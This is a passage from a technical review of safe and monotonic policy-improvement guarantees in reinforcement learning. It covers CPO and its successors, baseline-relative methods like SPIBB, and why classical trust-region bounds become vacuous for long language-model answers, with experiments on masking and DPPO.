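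"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that had to either run in a circle without leaving a safe area or collect apples without touching bombs. In the two simplest tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit by the end of training. A method that adjusted a penalty on the cost during training usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it along the way. Fixed penalties were hard to set. When a four-legged robot ran in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn the reward.

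These results show approximate control of the expected cost. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous can satisfy it.

### Later attempts to tighten the limit

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the measure of divergence so that, in the idealized method, every policy in the trust region meets the cost limit. The practical version still has to estimate the cost. In the paper's experiments, it exceeded the limit by less than common alternatives did and achieved competitive returns.

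*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's trust region and its predictions from old data. Cantelli's inequality uses a random quantity's variance to bound the chance that it exceeds its mean by a given amount, so it can be used to limit the probability of a high cost. Like CPO's, the method's bound on the worst-case violation loosens as γ approaches 1 and leaves out estimation error.

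*ProSh* (2025) instead restricts the agent's actions directly and uses a learned backup policy. Its bounds apply during training and depend on the error in its learned estimate of the backup policy's cost.

The same paper classes both CPO and SPI as trust-region methods and objects that such methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe. The objection is sound for CPO if "safe" means meeting the cost limit exactly. SPI has no cost limit. Safety in SPI means that the return does not fall, and SPI does guarantee this when the values are exact.

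### What the papers cite

TRPO's bound resembles Pirotta's, but the papers' citations don't show that it was derived from his. The 2015 TRPO paper mentions his work in one sentence near the end, which says that he and his co-authors also built on Kakade and Langford's results and derived different algorithms. The paper cites their 2013 work on safe policy iteration but not his policy-gradient paper from the same year. Achiam wrote in 2016 that the two groups had extended CPI "separately". The main text of the PPO paper credits Kakade and Langford with the objective and does not cite Pirotta.

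CPO engages more closely with the 2013 work. Achiam and colleagues say that their bound extends and tightens the results of Kakade and Langford, Pirotta, and Schulman. They also show how to recover a bound given in *Safe Policy Iteration*, up to constant factors, by replacing the average distance with the maximum. They too leave out the 2013 policy-gradient paper. In their acknowledgements, they note that Peter Chen had independently derived an equivalent bound.

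In 2021, Metelli and colleagues claimed that the policy-gradient paper was the first to use the KL form of the bound, and that later work, including TRPO and CPO, frequently adopted it. The dates are consistent with the first claim. However, TRPO cites a statistics text by David Pollard for the inequality that links the two distances, and CPO cites a textbook by Csiszár and Körner, so "adopted" is accurate only in the sense that they also used the KL form.

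The averaged bound, for which Metelli and colleagues acknowledge the CPO paper, goes back a year further, to Achiam's 2016 paper.

### Guarantees relative to a baseline

Two other guarantees go by names such as "safe" or "conservative". Both compare the agent with a fixed baseline, such as the policy a company already uses, instead of with its own previous policy.

The first requires high confidence that a new policy is at least as good as the baseline, usually from existing data alone. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses part of the data to propose a policy and the rest to test it. If the test can't show with the required confidence that the policy's return exceeds a chosen threshold, the method outputs no policy.

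Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) consider every model of the environment that is consistent with the data and choose the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline. SPIBB (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) copies the baseline's probabilities for actions with too little data and optimizes the others. Its guarantee allows the new policy to perform slightly worse than the baseline.

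The second guarantee covers the reward accumulated during learning. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and Pirotta (2020) require that the agent's cumulative expected reward never fall below a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned. The agent tries promising but uncertain policies when it has built up enough of a surplus, and otherwise runs the baseline. It can therefore run a policy that does worse than the baseline, as long as earlier gains make up for the loss.

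Suppose the baseline has a return of 50, the required fraction is 100 percent, and the agent runs three policies in turn, each for the same length of time.

| Returns of the three policies | Never worse than the previous policy | Never worse than the baseline | Running total never below the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | yes | no | no |
| 50, 80, 60 | no | yes | yes |
| 50, 80, 20 | no | no | yes |

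An agent that improves monotonically from a poor start can stay below the baseline throughout. If it starts from the baseline, monotonic improvement implies both other guarantees, so it is the strictest of the three. Papini and colleagues' own method learns slowly, and they suggest a fixed performance threshold as a less strict alternative for future work.

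## Whether the guarantees matter in practice

The case against improvement guarantees has three premises: the steps that the bounds certify are too small to be useful, certifying even those steps takes too much data, and successful methods such as TRPO and PPO have dropped the guarantee, so it can't explain their success. The evidence largely supports the premises about step size and data, except in small problems with short horizons. The third is harder to settle, because a method can keep the idea of limiting each update without keeping the proof.

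### Step sizes with estimated values

Metelli and colleagues ran CPI and safe policy iteration (SPI) on the four-state chain with values estimated from samples, γ set to 0.5 and a required accuracy of 0.05. CPI took about 262 iterations and the SPI variants took 15 to 17, so a better bound eliminated most of the iterations.

The low discount factor helped, though. With sampled values, SPI's certified coefficient is proportional to (1−γ)²/γ. For the same estimated advantage and the same distance between policies, it is 45 times larger at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0.9, and almost 5,000 times larger than at γ = 0.99. Metelli and colleagues chose γ = 0.8 for their blackjack experiment to make the algorithms less cautious. That choice also changes the goal, because a reward five steps away counts for about a third of its value.

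They also tried a linear approximation of the values on the chain, where a constant mixing coefficient of 0.5, tuned by hand, reached the optimal policy quickly. A partial step was enough, even without a bound to set its size, but they had to find that size by trial and error, and on real hardware each failed trial means running a bad policy. Eshwar and colleagues add that in these experiments greedy policy iteration often learned fast but could stall or oscillate, while CPI and SPI reached better policies in some problems.

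### The cost in data

On the four-state chain, CPI and single-coefficient SPI each used 1.9 million transitions per iteration, while SPI with a coefficient per state used 13.3 million. In total, CPI used roughly 500 million transitions, single-coefficient SPI 30 million and per-state SPI 200 million, for a problem with eight state-action pairs. Per-state SPI needed fewer iterations than the single-coefficient version but far more data overall.

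Larger problems need more data. To choose a target policy, the algorithm must accurately estimate the values of all candidates simultaneously. In Metelli and colleagues' analysis, the number of runs required grows with the square of the number of actions and with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. If every deterministic policy is a candidate, that logarithm is proportional to the number of states. Going from 2 actions to 20 multiplies the data required by at least 100. For the prison task, another of their benchmarks, Metelli and colleagues did not use the theoretical sample sizes. The updates still follow the bound's formula, but the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold with the stated confidence.

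Thomas and colleagues, whose own method tests each proposed policy on separate data, argued that Kakade and Langford never meant CPI to be a practical safe algorithm, and that their analysis was meant to show how CPI scales to larger problems. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments on a small gridworld, CPI needed more runs than the plots could show before it changed the policy even once.

Guarantees relative to a fixed baseline have the same drawback, and some have had faulty proofs. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues examined Soft-SPIBB, a variant of the SPIBB method that allows larger changes to the baseline where there is more data. (Here "safe policy improvement" means learning from recorded data, and is unrelated to Pirotta's algorithm with the same initials.) The proof for Soft-SPIBB assumes that the uncertainty about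 the next state and action is at most slightly larger than the uncertainty about the current ones. Scholl and colleagues give the counterexample of a state that leads with equal probability to n others. Each of those receives about 1/n of the data, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. When the discount factor γ is above 0.71, two successor states are enough to violate the assumption.

They repaired the algorithm and the proof, then tested how useful valid bounds are in practice. In their benchmark, a boat on a river with 25 positions earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. The baseline policy scores 29.5. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 points, the original SPIBB would need to observe an action nearly two million times in a given position before changing how often it takes that action there. With a million recorded steps in total, the repaired method averaged 32.1 in the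 worst 1 percent of its runs, but its guarantee was only 21.5, close to the 20.7 scored by choosing actions at random.

Loose statistical bounds explain part of that gap. When Scholl and colleagues switched to an inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns, the worst-case average rose to 35.4 under the same guarantee. The bounds also held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests they could be tighter. Even so, useful guarantees needed far more data than such a small problem seems to justify.

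### Success without the guarantee

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested on simulated robots whether TRPO and PPO behave as their theory describes. Standard implementations estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the estimate with fresh samples of that size, the results often pointed in quite different directions. They also compared the objective the algorithms maximize with the actual return, measured with far more data. Later in training, steps that raised the objective often failed to raise the return.

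*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, looked at seemingly minor details of PPO's code, such as scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and choosing the initial weights carefully. They removed these details from PPO and added them to TRPO.

| Task and algorithm | Score without the code details | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
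| Walker2d, PPO | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 674 | 806 |
| Humanoid, TRPO | 586 | 1,030 |

On Walker2d, implementation details added 557 points to PPO's score. PPO and TRPO differed by at most 242 points when both had these details or both lacked them. PPO with the details but no clipping also scored higher than PPO with clipping but no details.

PPO's advantage over TRPO therefore came largely from implementation details. Limits on the update may still be useful, because every algorithm in the table has one. Even without clipping, the falling learning rate restrained the updates. Andrychowicz and colleagues later varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 250,000 agents for *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They also found that details such as the initial policy mattered a great deal, but they recommended PPO's clipped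 objective over the alternatives they tried.

A defender of the bounds can reply that they may help a designer even when they guarantee no improvement. The penalty depends on the distance between the new policy and the policy that produced the data, which suggests limiting that distance and measuring it from the data-producing policy. Experiments can test whether both choices matter, and several groups have run such experiments with language models.

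### Why long answers defeat the classical bound

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, so training normally uses no discounting (γ = 1).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an answer has T tokens. Let v be the largest total variation distance between the old and new models' next-token probabilities after any text. The classical penalty then follows in four steps.

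1. At each position, the new model's expected advantage is at most 2v in size.
2. Every earlier token can shift the distribution of the text so far by up to v, so by position t the shift is at most (t−1)v.
3. The error at position t is at most twice the product of these two numbers, or 4(t−1)v².
4. Adding up all positions gives a penalty of 2T(T−1)v².

Doubling the length of the answer roughly quadruples the penalty. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The penalty is 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1. The estimated gain can't exceed 2Tv, where T is the number of tokens and v is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any token. The bound therefore can't guarantee an improvement once v passes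 1/(T−1), which is about 0.00024 for 4,096 tokens.

The discounted bounds behind TRPO do even worse, because their factor of 1/(1−γ)² is infinite at γ = 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that the certified trust region then contains only the old policy. Its radius in their formula is (1−γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1. The region shrinks to a single policy partly because the discounted formula doesn't account for the finite length of answers. With the penalty for answers of length T, a tiny certified region remains.

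*Fibration Policy Optimization* still uses the trust region as a guide to design but treats its radius as a setting to tune. It also shows how clipping could exactly reproduce a sample-based version of TRPO. All the sampled actions in a state would share one limit on their total movement, so the limit for each would shrink by the amount the others had already moved. PPO instead clips each action separately.

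### Tighter bounds and discarded answers

Li, Liu and colleagues reduce the penalty by measuring the shift in the text differently. KL divergence adds up from token to token, and total variation grows at most with the square root of that sum, so the shift by position t is at most √((t−1)k/2), where k is the largest KL divergence at any token. The penalty then grows with T to the power 1.5, which reduces it from 1,677 to 35 in the example. Another version uses the total variation V between the two models' distributions over complete answers. Its penalty is 4TvV, or 4.1 for v = 0.005 and V = 0.05.

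They describe their method as giving the first non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long answers, but their example doesn't support this. They call the classical bound vacuous because its penalty exceeds the maximum reward of 1, yet their own penalty of 4.1 exceeds it too. If the distributions over complete answers differ by only 0.05, the expected reward can't change by more than 0.05, which is about 80 times smaller than their penalty.

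Trust region masking addresses a mismatch between two copies of the same model. One system generates answers quickly, another computes the updates, and the two round numbers differently. Some models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In these models, a rounding difference can change which experts a token goes through and shift its probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The method compares the copies at every token and discards the whole answer if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any of them.

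The guarantee holds only if the divergence stays below the threshold for every text the model could produce, including texts that never appear in the sample. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that masking has nothing to remove when this condition is met. If masking does remove answers, the condition is false and the bound doesn't apply. Masking therefore works as a test of the condition and as protection against erratic updates. The researchers also derive a bound without this condition, but it subtracts the share of discarded answers from the guaranteed gain. They advise keeping at least 70 percent of the answers, and discarding the other 30 percent would lower the guaranteed gain by 0.3 when the maximum reward is 1.

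The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. PPO's clipping made the mismatch worse and lowered scores on the AIME 2025 competition, while masking kept training stable and scores rising. The threshold that worked was a KL divergence of 0.05, 500 times the value in the worked example, so the bounds don't explain the stability. Limits of 0.1 on the largest divergence and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. The basic method also penalizes long reasoning, because a longer answer has more tokens that can exceed the limit.

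### Limiting divergence instead of ratios

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO limits the wrong quantity, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although less than 1 percent of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percent of the probability, but the ratio is about 0.81, which is within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

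Their method, DPPO, replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on the estimated divergence. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. DPPO blocks an update only if this change is too large and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value.

Qi and colleagues tested the need for a trust region by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually solve them all. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Many implementations measure the change from a recomputed copy of the old model instead of from the system that generated the answers. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, it collapsed too. A designer would expect this from the bound,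 since its penalty measures the distance from the policy that produced the data.

They then looked for the weakest limit that would prevent collapse. Blocking updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in answers with below-average rewards was enough, while a limit of 0.8 failed. At most 0.5 percent of updates were large enough to be blocked at the 0.5 limit. This is good evidence that trust regions help, but the limit that worked is about 2,000 times wider than 0.00024, the point at which the classical bound no longer gives any guarantee for a 4,096-token answer.

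Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the total variation summed over an average answer, and they recommend it for long answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, its penalty is four times that sum. The estimated gain can't exceed twice the sum, so the bound can limit how large a loss could be but can't guarantee an improvement.

In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher maths scores than GRPO, a common variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Several competing methods became unstable or collapsed.

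*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* extends the idea to many measures of divergence. The version that did best in experiments uses the KL divergence and weights each token's term by the token's old probability. It raised average scores by 50 percent in maths and 14 percent in coding over the usual PPO-style limit. The paper's theorem doesn't explain why KL divergence did better than total variation, because it derives the KL bound from the total-variation bound through a further inequality, so the KL bound is never tighter.

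### Guarantees with approximate values

Eshwar and colleagues presented conservative reliable policy iteration (CRPI), a CPI-style method for approximate values, at AISTATS in 2026. CRPI keeps its estimates from exceeding the true values by requiring that, for every state and action, the estimated value be no greater than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step under the current policy. If rewards are never negative, the estimates can start at zero everywhere. In each round, the algorithm looks for the estimate farthest from the previous one among those that meet this condition and are nowhere lower than before.

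CRPI then sets the mixing coefficient much as SPI does, but uses the underestimates. Suppose the old policy's return is 50, the estimate is 45 and the guaranteed gain over the estimate is 2. The new policy's return is then guaranteed to be at least 47, so it could still be 3 lower than the old policy's.

Eshwar and colleagues tested the method on a stock-control problem with 50 stock levels and 50 order sizes, using a linear approximation with 75 random features. Reliable policy iteration (RPI), which uses the same underestimates but switches fully to the greedy policy, had the best average results. CPI and SPI often estimated returns very close to the true values but produced worse policies. CRPI's results were competitive but varied more between runs.

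On the 50-state chain, RPI again had the best reported averages, CRPI came close and CPI learned very slowly, even though the paper's introduction says CRPI often found better final policies there. In both problems, the cautious value estimates seem to have helped more than the cautious steps.

The experiments on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, used neural networks and tested only a version of RPI that penalized breaking the condition on the estimate instead of strictly requiring it. This version scored 320 on Walker2d, compared with 200 for the standard algorithm DDPG, and 632 on HalfCheetah, compared with 565. These scores are low. Engstrom and colleagues' PPO had reached 3,292 on an earlier version of Walker2d. The estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, with small violations early in training. Because these runs used neither the strict condition nor the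 conservative update, they don't test CRPI's guarantee.

The strict method can also stop improving too early if the model can't represent a higher estimate that meets the condition. Eshwar and colleagues accept this because the same condition prevents harmful updates.
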